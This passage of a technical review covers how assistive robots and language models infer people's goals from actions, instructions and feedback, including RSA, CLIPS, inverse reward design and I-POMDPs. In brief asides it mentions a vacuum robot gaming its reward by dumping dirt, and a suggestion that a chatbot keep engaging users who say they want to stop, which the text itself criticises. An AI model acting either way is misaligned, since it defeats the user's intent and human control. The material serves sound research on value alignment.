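Lazarski and Fisac's result holds for any initial belief strictly between 0 and 1 because a perfectly rational person acts on even the smallest advantage. When the person is only fairly rational, the robot's initial belief still matters a great deal. Suppose the robot starts out 99% sure of B and β_R is 1. Someone who wants B gains only 0.017 points by starting on top, so a person with β = 5 starts there barely more than half the time. A side placement then raises the pragmatic robot's belief in A from 1% to only 1.9%, and the robot builds B. A literal robot's belief in A would rise to at most 2.0%. The person's β would have to be about 270 for the pragmatic robot to reach even odds.

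A robot can skip this calculation and treat a side placement as proof of A, as it would be if the person were perfectly rational. This makes the robot easy to steer, but also easy to mislead by accident. A literal person who wants B will start at the side half the time, and the robot will then build A. Lazarski and Fisac respond that a pragmatic robot at least gives people more control over the outcome.

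### When one round is enough

One round of recursion does not solve every assistance game. Lazarski and Fisac base their approach on QMDP, an approximation for POMDPs that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in 1995. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that QMDP assumes all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. It calculates each action's value in each hidden state as if the agent knew everything from then on, then averages these values using the agent's current belief.

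QMDP's assumption that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step is usually too optimistic. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) points out that the method ignores the value of gathering information. In the tiger problem, a QMDP planner that could either listen at a small penalty or wait without one would keep waiting forever, because it always plans as if the tiger's location will be known at the next step.

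The assumption is correct if the human's next action really does reveal her goal. Lazarski and Fisac give two conditions under which the shortcut leads to an exact solution:

1. Every goal has at least one signalling action, and none of a pedagogic human's best actions for one goal is also a best action for another.
2. Signalling costs nothing. After any of these actions, a robot that replies well can achieve the oracle value, meaning the most the pair could have earned if the robot had known the goal from the beginning.

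A game is action-separable if it meets both conditions. The conditions apply to a particular state and belief, so a game can become action-separable partway through. The block game is not action-separable at the first block, when the person has only one kind of move, but it is once the stack has two blocks. She can then start at the side for A or on top for B, and both lead to the maximum score of 2.

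This solution is optimal. The human's action identifies her goal, so the robot chooses the best reply to it, and the pair earns the oracle value, which no pair of policies can exceed. Since both players receive the same reward, neither can gain by changing policy alone, so the two policies also form an equilibrium.

The second condition rules out much of what people call teaching, such as showing a robot where the spare coffee is, because the lesson takes time. The office-supplies game is not action-separable either, because the human sometimes makes less valuable items to send a better signal, and its three actions are too few to give each possible θ its own signal. In action-separable games, people can inform the robot just by choosing carefully among moves that are equally good for the task.

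### Finding the signals, and running out of them

Lazarski and Fisac turn the construction into an algorithm called Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response. It takes the current state, the robot's belief and a value of β_R, and proceeds as follows:

1. Find the literal human's best actions for each goal.
2. For each action the human could take, work out the literal robot's belief and how often it would make each reply.
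3. Use these replies to find the pedagogic human's best actions for each goal.
4. Stop and report failure if two goals share a best action, or if any of these actions would prevent the pair from earning the oracle value.
5. Otherwise, return the list of signals for each goal.

The robot then uses the list in reverse to look up which goal the person's action stands for, and responds in the best way for that goal.

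The running time is proportional to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|, the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions, which is 8 in the block game. Lazarski and Fisac describe the method as no harder than planning with a robot that already knows the goal, whereas the general problem requires planning over everything the robot might come to believe. The choice of β_R matters little in theory but can cause rounding errors in practice. At b = 1/4 and β_R = 100, ordinary floating-point arithmetic would round away the advantage of starting B on top, and the algorithm would wrongly report that the two goals share an action.

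The evidence for the method is the proof and calculations for the block game. Lazarski and Fisac computed both robots' beliefs for a range of initial beliefs and levels of rationality, and the results match the theory. They did not test the method with people, so it is still unknown whether someone who wants B would think to start on top. Ho and colleagues' teaching experiments make this plausible, but their participants had clear instructions to teach. Someone stacking blocks with a robot may not notice that the order could matter.

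The method also needs at least as many actions as goals. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of Minecraft, a player has over 20,000 possible actions, but only a small share are valid at any moment. Even if all 20,000 were valid and each signalled a different house, one action could distinguish only 20,000 of the roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Identifying any house with certainty would take more than 90 actions, even if each were chosen perfectly.

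For larger problems, the robot would have to narrow down the goals over several actions. In the simplest case, which Lazarski and Fisac call split leverage, one action is the best choice for more than one goal. If a person had one move for coffee or tea and another for soup, the robot could rule out soup after seeing the first move but would still have to choose between coffee and tea. The algorithm reports failure in such cases, and Lazarski and Fisac leave a multi-step version to future work. That version could not assume that one action removes all uncertainty, so it would have to weigh how much each action reveals against how much it contributes to the task.

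## Interpreting instructions by asking why they were given

People can also tell a robot what they want. In the block game, a person could signal her goal only by where she placed a block, and the robot had to work out what each placement meant. Words have meanings that the person and the robot already know, so the recursion can start from those meanings. But people rarely say everything they mean. "Can you get me the blue one?" is often enough for a listener who can see what the speaker is doing and considers why she chose those words.

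### What else the speaker could have said

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating by following four maxims: saying as much as the listener needs and no more (Quantity), saying what is true (Quality), saying what is relevant (Relation) and saying it clearly (Manner). If someone says that some of the plates are clean, listeners conclude that others are dirty, because a helpful speaker who knew that all of them were clean would have said so. Grice called this an implicature, an unstated meaning that listeners infer from the speaker's choice of words.

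Michael Frank and Noah Goodman put this reasoning into equations in 2012. Their framework, Rational Speech Acts (RSA), has a literal listener L₀, a speaker S who imagines that listener, and a pragmatic listener L₁ who imagines that speaker. For an utterance u and an object o that the speaker might want:

L₀(o | u) ∝ true(u, o) × P(o)

S(u | o) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(o | u) − cost(u)])

L₁(o | u) ∝ S(u | o) × P(o)

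The term true(u, o) is 1 if the words apply to the object and 0 if they don't, and P(o) is the prior probability that the speaker wants the object. The speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object, with a penalty for long or awkward phrases. The parameter α sets how carefully she chooses. With α = 1 and no penalty, this is the same recursion that Shafto and colleagues used for teaching by example.

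Suppose a red mug, a blue mug and a blue bowl are on a table, the speaker is equally likely to want any of them, and she can say one word: "red", "blue", "mug" or "bowl". A literal robot that hears "blue" gives the blue mug and the blue bowl a probability of 1/2 each. A speaker who wants the bowl can do better than that by saying "bowl", which leaves no doubt. With α = 1 and no costs, she chooses like this:

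| She wants | "red" | "blue" | "mug" | "bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Blue mug | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue bowl | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The pragmatic robot compares the entries in the "blue" column. Someone who wants the blue mug says "blue" half the time, and someone who wants the bowl says it a third of the time, so the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the mug and 0.4 to the bowl. More rounds of recursion would raise the mug's probability only to 2/3, but a more careful speaker would raise it further. At α = 4, someone who wants the bowl says "blue" only 6% of the time, and a robot that accounts for this assigns the mug a probability of 0.89.

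Context can easily outweigh this inference. If the speaker is holding a box of cereal, the robot might start out 80% sure that she wants the bowl and 20% sure that she wants the blue mug. If she chooses her words as in the table, hearing "blue" lowers its belief in the bowl only to 73%. To interpret instructions well, a robot therefore needs a good estimate of what the person is doing, as well as a model of how she chooses her words.

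Tyulina (2025), in *What Do You Think I Thought You'd Think?*, observes that designers of conversational software have used Grice's maxims to recognise what users intend, but often have not modelled what users expect the software to conclude. Tyulina proposes adding RSA modules to such systems but reports no experiments.

### An instruction as part of a shared plan

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that interprets a person's instructions together with her actions. Unlike the table of mugs example, its main test involves an ongoing task, a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. A person wants one of four gems in a grid of corridors, and locked doors often block the way. Each door opens with a key of the same colour, and both the person and the robot can fetch keys and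 unlock doors. The person typically takes a few steps and then says something like "Can you pass me the red key?" when the grid contains three red keys.

CLIPS assumes that the person plans for both of them at once, as if she were directing a team of two. For a goal g, she chooses pairs of actions by a version of the Boltzmann formula:

π(a_H, a_R | s) ∝ exp(−β × C(s, a_H, a_R; g))

Here C is the expected cost of reaching the goal after those two actions. She does her half of the plan and expects the robot to do the other half. Tan and colleagues chose this assumption because it avoids nested reasoning, in which the person would have to estimate what the robot believes. They took the idea from research on joint intentionality, which describes how people who cooperate think of themselves as one group with one goal.

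An instruction, in this model, is a short summary of the joint plan. CLIPS runs the plan forward, keeps the actions that people tend to mention, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door, and picks up to three of them at random. The result is a command c in a formal notation, for example "robot hands human a key, where the key is red". A language model then estimates how likely a person would be to express that command in the words u that the robot heard, after reading 18 examples of commands paired with ordinary sentences. Several commands could lie behind the same words, so CLIPS adds them up:

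P(u | plan) = Σ_c P(u | c) × P(c | plan)

The language model's job is narrow. It judges phrasing, while a planning program works out which plans make sense for which gem. Bayes' rule combines the evidence from words and movements:

b′(g) ∝ b(g) × P(her actions | plan for g) × P(u | plan for g)

This formula leaves out the robot's own actions so that the robot doesn't treat them as evidence of what the person wants. If it did, then after standing still for a few turns it could become convinced that she wants a gem she can reach alone, since any other joint plan would have had the robot moving. Tan and colleagues point out that earlier models of cooperation had this flaw.

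To choose how to help, CLIPS averages the remaining cost over the goals it still considers possible and takes the action with the lowest average. In one puzzle with two red doors, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and she could want either the blue gem or the green one. The robot opens the door that leads to both. This averaging method is the QMDP shortcut that Lazarski and Fisac also use. It assigns no value to asking a question, even when the answer would reveal the person's goal.

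Tan and colleagues compared CLIPS on 30 of these puzzles with several alternatives, and with the judgements of 100 people who each saw 15 puzzles. In the table, precision is the share of the chosen help that belonged to the best plan:

| | Probability given to the true goal | Precision of the help |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS with words only | 0.55 | 0.90 |
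| CLIPS with actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Literal instruction following | no goal inferred | 0.65 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 |

With four gems, random guessing would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the person's movements alone revealed very little about her goal. Her movements were much more useful for interpreting what she said. The literal assistant in the table followed the instruction in whatever way took the least effort, such as fetching the nearest red key, and its plans took about one and a half times as long as those of CLIPS. When the person asked for one red key but needed two to reach her gem, the literal assistant brought only one, while CLIPS brought both.

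A second test used 25 problems in a simulated household. In one, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer from the plates that the person wants three of each. CLIPS again beat the literal assistant, with a precision of 0.87 against 0.64.

These results show that context resolves a lot of ambiguity, but they provide less evidence about recursion. The speaker in CLIPS picks what to mention at random and never checks whether the robot might misunderstand, so an unclear "blue" would not lead her to say "bowl" instead. She is useful as a model because she has a sensible plan that includes the robot. Tan and colleagues also wrote the instructions themselves, drawing on examples of real communication, and the simulated person followed a joint plan much like the one CLIPS expects. The 100 participants judged other people's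 instructions and gave none of their own.

A robot may also mishear spoken instructions, and the same calculation can help. Suppose a sound fits "ball" better than "bowl", by 60 to 40, but the person has just poured milk into a jug and set out cereal, which makes her 20 times as likely to ask for a bowl as for a ball. The robot should then be 93% sure that she said "bowl". Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *SIFToM*, which uses the person's probable goal and joint plan to help a robot make out unclear speech.

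### Newer language models on similar puzzles

GPT-4V's poor score in the CLIPS study is a weak guide to what language models can do now, because GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, dates from 2023. The test was also hard, since GPT-4V received a single picture of the grid and no worked examples, whereas CLIPS had an exact description of the grid and a purpose-built planner. Tan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4V struggled with the spatial reasoning and planning that the puzzles require, which would lower its score even if it understood people well.

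In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) adapted 16 of the CLIPS grids into 20 new problems and described them to language models in text. Eight of the instructions were clear, and the other twelve were incomplete or ambiguous, such as "Give me a red key for this door?" when two red doors blocked the way to the gem. Each model had to identify the gem the person wanted and propose a plan. Fifty-two students did the same for ten problems each.

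With two worked problems, the same number the students saw, GPT-4o identified the right goal in 50% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 60%, compared with 80% for the students. With seven worked examples of the reasoning and some extra rules, including advice to apply theory of mind, GPT-4o rose to 85% and DeepSeek-R1 to 80%. The smaller Gemma 3 reached only 30%. The study can't establish that GPT-4o is better than the students, because one problem accounts for five percentage points and the students never got the longer set of examples. But it shows that general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025 could solve many of these puzzles without a separate planner, at least when given worked examples.

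The models were worse at recognising when an instruction needed no interpretation. Saad and colleagues asked them to label each instruction as clear or unclear. Given two worked examples, GPT-4o called all 20 instructions unclear. Given seven, it still called five of the eight clear instructions unclear. A robot that made this mistake would look for hidden meanings in "Please unlock the blue door" even when there is only one blue door.

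### From one instruction to lasting preferences

A robot that fetches the right key may not have learned anything it can use later. For value learning, it needs to infer the person's goal parameter θ from her words. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied this with a flight-booking game. Suppose a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight", which also happens to be the most expensive. A program that learns only from the booking might conclude that she likes expensive flights. But she could have said "the expensive flight" and didn't, which suggests that the airline mattered more to her.

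Lin and colleagues model a speaker who has two reasons for choosing her words. She wants the right flight now, and she wants the assistant to learn what she likes so that it can book other flights later:

S(u | θ, options) = λ × P_action(u | θ, options) + (1 − λ) × P_reward(u | θ)

P_action is the probability that she would use these words to get her best available flight booked. It contains a small recursion because she picks words that would lead a simpler listener to that flight. P_reward is the probability that she would use them to describe her preferences in general. The parameter λ sets how short-sighted she is, and Lin and colleagues fixed it at 0.5. After every instruction, the assistant applies Bayes' rule to S to update its belief about θ.

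To get realistic language, they paired up online workers for 813 games. One player saw a secret set of preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops, and told the other which of three flights to book. The instructions ranged from "i like the flight that is $64", which is useless for any other set of flights, to "anything but american". Lin and colleagues then measured how often each model could pick the best of three new flights:

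| What the assistant learned from | Correct choices on new flights |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the words pick out | 52.8% |
| Only the words as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Guessing would give 33%, and an assistant that knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the others would get 60%. Most of the gain came from treating words as descriptions of preferences. Combining these descriptions with evidence from people's flight choices added little on average, though it helped more in longer games. People kept mentioning the same one or two strong preferences, while each new choice of flight revealed something about the features they never mentioned.

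Lin and colleagues tried a version in which the speaker also considered how a listener would interpret her description of her preferences, and found no improvement over a speaker who just describes them. The assistant's main difficulty was telling whether a remark like "i like the cheap jetblue flight" meant that the speaker liked JetBlue or was only pointing out a flight.

People also comment on what a robot has already done. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. Only the teacher could see what each shape was worth, and the teacher sent the learner messages between rounds. Nobody told the teachers what kind of feedback to give. In 63% of rounds they evaluated what the learner had just done ("Good job"), in 34% they described what was valuable ("I think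 Yellow is bad"), and in 6% they named a better move ("Top left would have been better"). Some messages did more than one of these things.

Sumers and colleagues turn each message into a number for how positive it is and a list f of the features it concerns. For "I think Yellow is bad", the list contains only yellow. For "Good job", it contains everything the robot just collected. They then look for weights w, one for each feature, that explain the numbers:

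positivity of the message ≈ f · w

This is linear regression, with the person's preferences as the unknown slopes. If the teacher says "Good job" after the robot collects a pink square and a blue circle, the robot can't tell which of them the teacher liked, but it can after a few rounds with different shapes. Sumers and colleagues tested the method with new human teachers. A version that used only the explicit content of messages learned successfully, and a "pragmatic" version with added assumptions about what teachers imply came close to human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. Those assumptions are fixed rules inspired by Grice, and the learner does not simulate a teacher who is simulating it.

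### Reading a reward function in context

Sometimes the instruction is a reward function that a designer wrote. An ordinary reinforcement learning system takes it literally, as Russell and Norvig's dirt-dumping vacuum robot does. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed an alternative called inverse reward design. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and tries to infer which situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

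Let θ̃ be the written reward, θ the true one, and M̃ the environment that the designer had in mind. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that would produce good behaviour in M̃:

P(θ̃ | θ, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V(θ̃; θ, M̃))

V is how well a robot that follows θ̃ in M̃ would do, as measured by θ. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer θ. The formula has the same form as the one for the RSA speaker, with a reward function in place of a word and a robot that obeys it in place of the literal listener.

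Suppose the vacuum's designer imagined rooms that were already dirty and a robot that couldn't empty its bag. In those rooms, rewarding each act of cleaning leads to the same behaviour as rewarding a clean floor, so a designer who wanted either one could equally well have written the first reward. The robot therefore can't infer from the written reward which one the designer wanted, and it falls back on its prior. Now suppose the robot can dump dirt and starts out 90% sure that people want clean floors. If dumping a bag and cleaning up again is worth 1 when acts of cleaning are what count and −1 when they aren't, the expected value is −0.8, so the robot leaves the dirt in the bag.

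The robot can make this inference only if it knows which situations the designer had in mind. If it wrongly assumes that the designer had thought about dumping, it will conclude that dumping is allowed because the reward function doesn't cover it. The robot must also include the true objective among the possibilities it considers. If it is still unsure of the objective, it can act cautiously or consult the designer, but it cannot recover a preference that the reward function contains no evidence about.

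### Goals that nobody listed in advance

CLIPS chooses among four gems or up to twelve household tasks, and the flight assistant works from the eight features that could matter. A person at home may want something that isn't on any list, and may not know exactly what until partway through the conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game to cover this. Its open-universe assistance game replaces the single fixed θ with a changing set of goals. Someone might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" when the assistant asks about allergies. Goals leave the set once the assistant has met them.

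Nobody can solve such a game exactly, because a goal can be any sentence. Ma and colleagues approximate a solution with a program called GOOD, in which a language model proposes possible goals after each round of conversation, removes those that no longer fit, and ranks the rest. One version ranks them in a tournament, where the model repeatedly judges which of two sets of goals is more likely given the conversation, and each set's score is its share of wins.

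The tournament can only select a goal that has already been proposed, and a test on 30 multiple-choice questions evaluated proposing and ranking separately. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, the tournament picked it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate succeeded about 60% of the time. When the model had to propose the candidates itself, the tournament got 33% right, no better than the alternatives.

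In shopping, household and programming tasks, at least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than assistants that kept no explicit list of goals. Most of the users were simulated, and language models gave most of the scores. In small checks, people ranked the methods much as the models did. GOOD's practical advantage may be that a user can read its list of goals and see which one is wrong.

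GOOD learns from conversation alone. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) also uses the person's actions, as CLIPS does, and lets the robot ask questions. In its example, a person says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starts boiling water. The robot guesses that she is making pasta and fetches some, then asks whether she wants red or white sauce, since the ingredients would allow either.

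Their system, BALI, decides when to ask by comparing its uncertainty with the cost of interrupting. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p(g) log p(g), which is zero when one goal is certain and log n when n goals are equally likely. BALI asks when

H > C_q × log n

so the cost C_q works as a threshold on the share of the maximum possible uncertainty. With four possible dishes at 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, that share is 68%. The cost is highest just after a question and then falls, which stops the robot from asking several in a row. To choose a question, BALI estimates how much each would reduce its uncertainty on average. "Warm or chilled?" is a good one if the options are oatmeal and parfait.

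In 967 simulated cooking sessions averaging about 23 steps, BALI without questions made 4.9 unnecessary steps per session, against 13.4 for GOOD. The two were about equally good at naming the dish, with 57.5% and 56.7% of guesses correct, so the difference must come mostly from how BALI chose its actions. It looks a few steps ahead and favours steps that suit several likely dishes, while GOOD commits to its best guess. Asking about two questions per session raised BALI's accuracy to 75–79% and cut its unnecessary steps to three or four.

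The simulated people in this study described their meals with pairs of words such as "sweet" and "breakfast". Ghose and colleagues used every pair that fitted at least one recipe, then picked one of the matching recipes at random. Because nobody chose the words to help the robot, a pragmatic listener would have gained nothing by considering which words were left out. Ghose and colleagues also ran three sessions with a real robot arm, which needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step. In a salad session, it correctly used the answer "The bowl" to identify the dish, then made one mistake by pouring in oil.

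### Speakers who don't choose their words carefully

Pragmatic interpretation gives weight to what the speaker could have said but didn't. That is risky if she wasn't paying attention. In the mug example, a robot that assumes a careful speaker (α = 4) hears "blue" and is 89% sure she means the mug. If she just said the first true word that came to mind, the robot should be only 50% sure.

Some teachers in Sumers and colleagues' game misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages. These messages stayed in the data, so the results include the effect of careless teaching. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, evaluated their model on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, and its accuracy could well be lower with less careful speakers.

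One response is for the robot to assume less care from the speaker, either by lowering α or by allowing for more than one kind of speaker. If the robot thinks she is equally likely to be careful or careless, it will be 64% sure she means the mug when she says "blue". It can also learn which kind of speaker she is. Suppose it brings the mug and she says she meant the bowl. A careful speaker would have said "blue" for the bowl only 6% of the time and a careless one half the time, so the robot's belief that she is careless rises from 50% to 89%. The next time she says "blue", it will be only 52% sure she means the mug, so it should ask which one she means.

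Another reply is that much pragmatic interpretation doesn't depend on careful wording. If there are three plates on the table, the robot can infer that it should fetch three forks, however casually the person asks. CLIPS relies mainly on this kind of evidence, which requires only that the person's actions make sense given her goal.

There is also a danger that a robot will rely on context so much that it ignores the speaker's words. Tyulina argues that people who tell a chatbot "I don't want to talk to you anymore" typically expect it to try to win them back. Tyulina offers no data for this, and some users surely mean what they say. A robot that reasoned this way about "stop" would be hard to control. Inferring what a speaker left out is less risky than inferring the opposite of what she said.

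In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can adjust to a careless speaker. In their game, Build What I Mean, two simulated speakers tell a builder how to stack coloured blocks. Each gives 20 instructions and leaves out a colour or a number in 12 of them. A builder would naturally assume that the missing detail matches the previous stack. This is always right for one speaker, Pia, but only 4 times out of 12 for the other, Lisa, although everything Lisa does specify is reliable.

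The builder earns 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 5 for asking a question. If the natural assumption is right with probability p, relying on it earns 20p − 10 points on average, while asking earns 5. The builder should therefore ask whenever p is below 75%, which means never asking Pia and, after a few corrections, always asking Lisa when she leaves something out.

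None of the three models did this:

| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 hardly ever asked about missing details, and it scored below the 80% that a builder would get by always making the natural assumption and never slipping. Gemini asked about almost every missing detail, whoever was speaking, and wasted points on questions to Pia. Claude asked Lisa only slightly more often than it asked Pia.

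The models' confidence partly reflected the difference between the speakers. In a separate experiment without questions, Bila and colleagues had the models rate their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. Confidence was lower when Lisa left something out than when Pia did, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and only 0.1 for Claude. All three stayed confident when Lisa's instructions were complete. GPT-5.1 therefore had the information it needed to ask Lisa more questions but did not use it.

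People did adjust to the speaker. Among the 40 participants who asked any questions, half of the sample, questions came up in 37% of Lisa's trials and 28% of Pia's, even though nobody answered them. The comparison with the models isn't exact, since people lost no points for asking and gained nothing by it. The models also date from 2025, and their successors may handle the game better. Still, each of these models could fill in a missing colour as people do from the first instruction, but lacked a way to turn doubts about a particular speaker into a decision to ask her.

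## Modelling what the user thinks the robot knows

People often don't notice that a robot has misunderstood them. Suppose someone has shown a robot how she makes coffee, and it has learned how much sugar she takes but not when to add the milk. If she thinks it has understood everything, she will stop teaching too soon. If she thinks it is still confused about the sugar, she will repeat that lesson and may never get to the milk. A pragmatic robot could make matters worse by concluding from her silence that she doesn't take milk.

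In *Communicative Learning*, Yuan and Zhu (2023) separate what a student knows from what the teacher thinks the student knows, and treat when to stop teaching as a fundamental problem of learning. The assistance game avoids the problem by assuming the human can work out what the robot believes.

*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption in simulation. The simulated human estimates the robot's belief by particle filtering, keeping 100 guesses and giving more weight to those that would explain the robot's latest action. In a version of ChefWorld, her estimate matched the robot's belief after about 80 steps when her β was 10 and after about 260 when it was 1. At β = 0.5 it never settled. Even a good match did not guarantee that the robot was right about her goal, and the robot ended up less confident in her true preference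 at β = 10 than at β = 5.

A user would not spend 260 steps getting a salad made. The robot also assumes, when it interprets her actions, that her estimate of its belief is correct, so it cannot notice when she is wrong about what it believes. To notice this, it needs to track her estimate of its belief separately from the belief itself.

### A state that includes another mind

The standard framework for this is the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) introduced in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. In an ordinary POMDP, the hidden state describes only the world. In an I-POMDP, it is an interactive state (s, m), where s describes the world and m is a model of the other agent. The model can include what the other agent wants, what it believes and how it chooses its actions. Those beliefs can include a model of the first agent, and so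 on down to level 0, where the model no longer includes anyone else's reasoning.

Suppose a robot heard a person put away the spare coffee but did not see which of two cupboards she used. The interactive state includes which cupboard she used and whether she thinks the robot saw. The robot starts out 50% confident that she thinks it saw. If she thought it hadn't seen, she would point out the cupboard 80% of the time. If she thought it had, she would do so only 10% of the time. When she walks off without pointing, the robot's belief that she thinks it saw rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%. It still doesn't know where the coffee is, but it can now tell that she probably won't explain unless it asks.

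If it does ask, she will realise that it didn't see, so the robot has to update its model of her as well. With a_R and a_H for the robot's and the person's actions and o for what the robot observes, the general rule is

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) × P(a_H | m) × P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × P(o | s′, a_H, a_R) × P(m′ | m, s′, a_H, a_R)

The sum runs over the earlier states s, the earlier models m and the person's possible actions. The first four factors would also appear in a POMDP that included a person with a fixed policy. The last factor is new, and to calculate it the robot runs the person's belief update inside its own, considering what she might have observed and how that would have changed her beliefs.

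The computation this requires grows very quickly with each level of belief. Suppose the robot rounds all probabilities to the nearest tenth. Its belief about the two cupboards can then take 11 values. The person's belief about which of those 11 the robot holds can take 184,756 values, and the robot's belief about her belief can take about 10⁴⁶. The robot must also predict what each modelled person would do, which is itself a planning problem. With M models at each of l levels, it has to solve about M^l POMDPs, or 1,000 for ten models and three levels.

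*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) reduces the computation needed to track beliefs by using a sample of possible beliefs at each level instead of all of them. Sampling beliefs does not reduce the number of possible plans, which multiplies with every step the robot looks ahead. The paper presents another technique that substantially reduces this second problem but does not eliminate it.

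Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, argued that robots learning from people should use the I-POMDP framework despite the computation it requires. They expected useful conversation to emerge without anyone programming it. For example, a robot could interrupt a lesson to say that it already understands one point but is unsure about another. It could also notice that its teacher had misheard a question and correct her. Woodward and Wood did not test the proposal, and they left open how many levels of nested beliefs the robot should model.

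### Reading someone's beliefs from how they move

A robot can estimate a person's beliefs by predicting what she will conclude from what she has seen. To do this, it must know what she noticed and what she believed beforehand. It can then check the prediction against her behaviour, as with the person's silence in the cupboard example.

*Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) tested how much people's behaviour reveals about what they think a robot will do. In an online game, 102 people steered a character across a grid to a goal while avoiding contact with a simulated robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased the player. Brooks and Szafir knew what each player believed about the robot because they had told the player which behaviour to expect and checked that the player understood.

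They then tried to infer the player's belief about the robot from the player's moves alone, using inverse planning with that belief, rather than the player's goal, as the unknown. The program's first choice was right for 45.2% of paths, compared with 25% for random guessing. Most of its errors were between beliefs that call for similar behaviour. People stayed well away from the random robot and the chasing one, and passed close to the other two.

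This is evidence that people's movements reveal something about what they believe about a robot, although a single walk past the robot does not reveal enough for it to rely on. Accounting for players' beliefs did not clearly improve the program's guesses about which goal they were heading for. The beliefs were about how the robot would move rather than what it had learned, and the program treated them as fixed throughout.

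### A learner that notices its teacher's biases

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) presents a learner that tracks its teacher's changing beliefs about it and speaks up when they seem wrong. The teacher has to convey a rule for sorting cards into two bins. Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, each with three possible values. A rule assigns a different value of one feature to each bin, such as red to bin 1 and blue to bin 2. Cards with the third value, here green, can go in either bin. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible rules.

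The teacher can't convey this rule just by putting red cards in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, however many she uses, although that is the obvious approach. Those cards also fit a rule where green cards must go in bin 2 and blue cards can go in either bin, and another where green cards must go in bin 1 and red cards can go in either. To rule out both, she has to put a green card in each bin, even though green seems to have nothing to do with the rule. She also has to vary the other features so that the learner doesn't think the rule is about shape, and she can do all of this with four well-chosen cards.

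Callaghan and colleagues model two reasons why people might not choose them. The first is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles one's mental picture of it. A teacher who relies on it thinks red and blue cards convey the rule well because they look like the rule. The second is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. A teacher with this bias expects the learner to talk about red and blue, and may give little weight to a remark about diamonds.

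An unbiased teacher in the model judges a card or a statement by which rules it is consistent with. A biased teacher is also swayed by how similar the card or statement is to the rule, to a degree set by a weight. The model uses this distortion to represent both the representativeness heuristic, where it changes what the teacher thinks the learner will infer from her cards, and confirmation bias, where it changes what she infers from the learner's statements.

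To detect the biases, the learner keeps several models of the teacher with different weights. Each predicts what she will do next, and the learner raises its confidence in the models that predict correctly. If she plays another red card when an unbiased teacher would have tried a green one, the learner becomes more confident that she relies on the heuristic. The favoured model also estimates what she thinks the learner knows.

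The learner replies to every card and can make two kinds of statement. In a confidence statement, it says how sure it is about something that would be useful to settle, as in "I'm unsure if the Class is Color." In an understanding statement, it says what the teacher seems to be trying to convey, and it always follows this with a remaining doubt. For example, it might tell her that she seems to be teaching a rule about shape, but that it hasn't yet ruled out fill.

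To decide whether an understanding statement about a feature φ is worthwhile, the learner calculates

value = b(φ) × Σ_m P(m) × b_m(φ) × |b(φ) − b_m(φ)|

Here b(φ) is the learner's own belief in φ, P(m) is its confidence in teacher model m, and b_m(φ) is the belief that this teacher would attribute to it. If the learner is 50% sure that the rule is about shape, and is certain that the teacher thinks it is 90% sure, the value is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18, where 0.4 is the difference between the two beliefs. If the learner is instead certain that the teacher thinks it is 50% sure, the value is zero. The learner makes the statement when the value passes a threshold that Callaghan and colleagues set by experiment. Swapping the two beliefs gives the same value, so the learner also responds to teachers who underestimate how sure it is.

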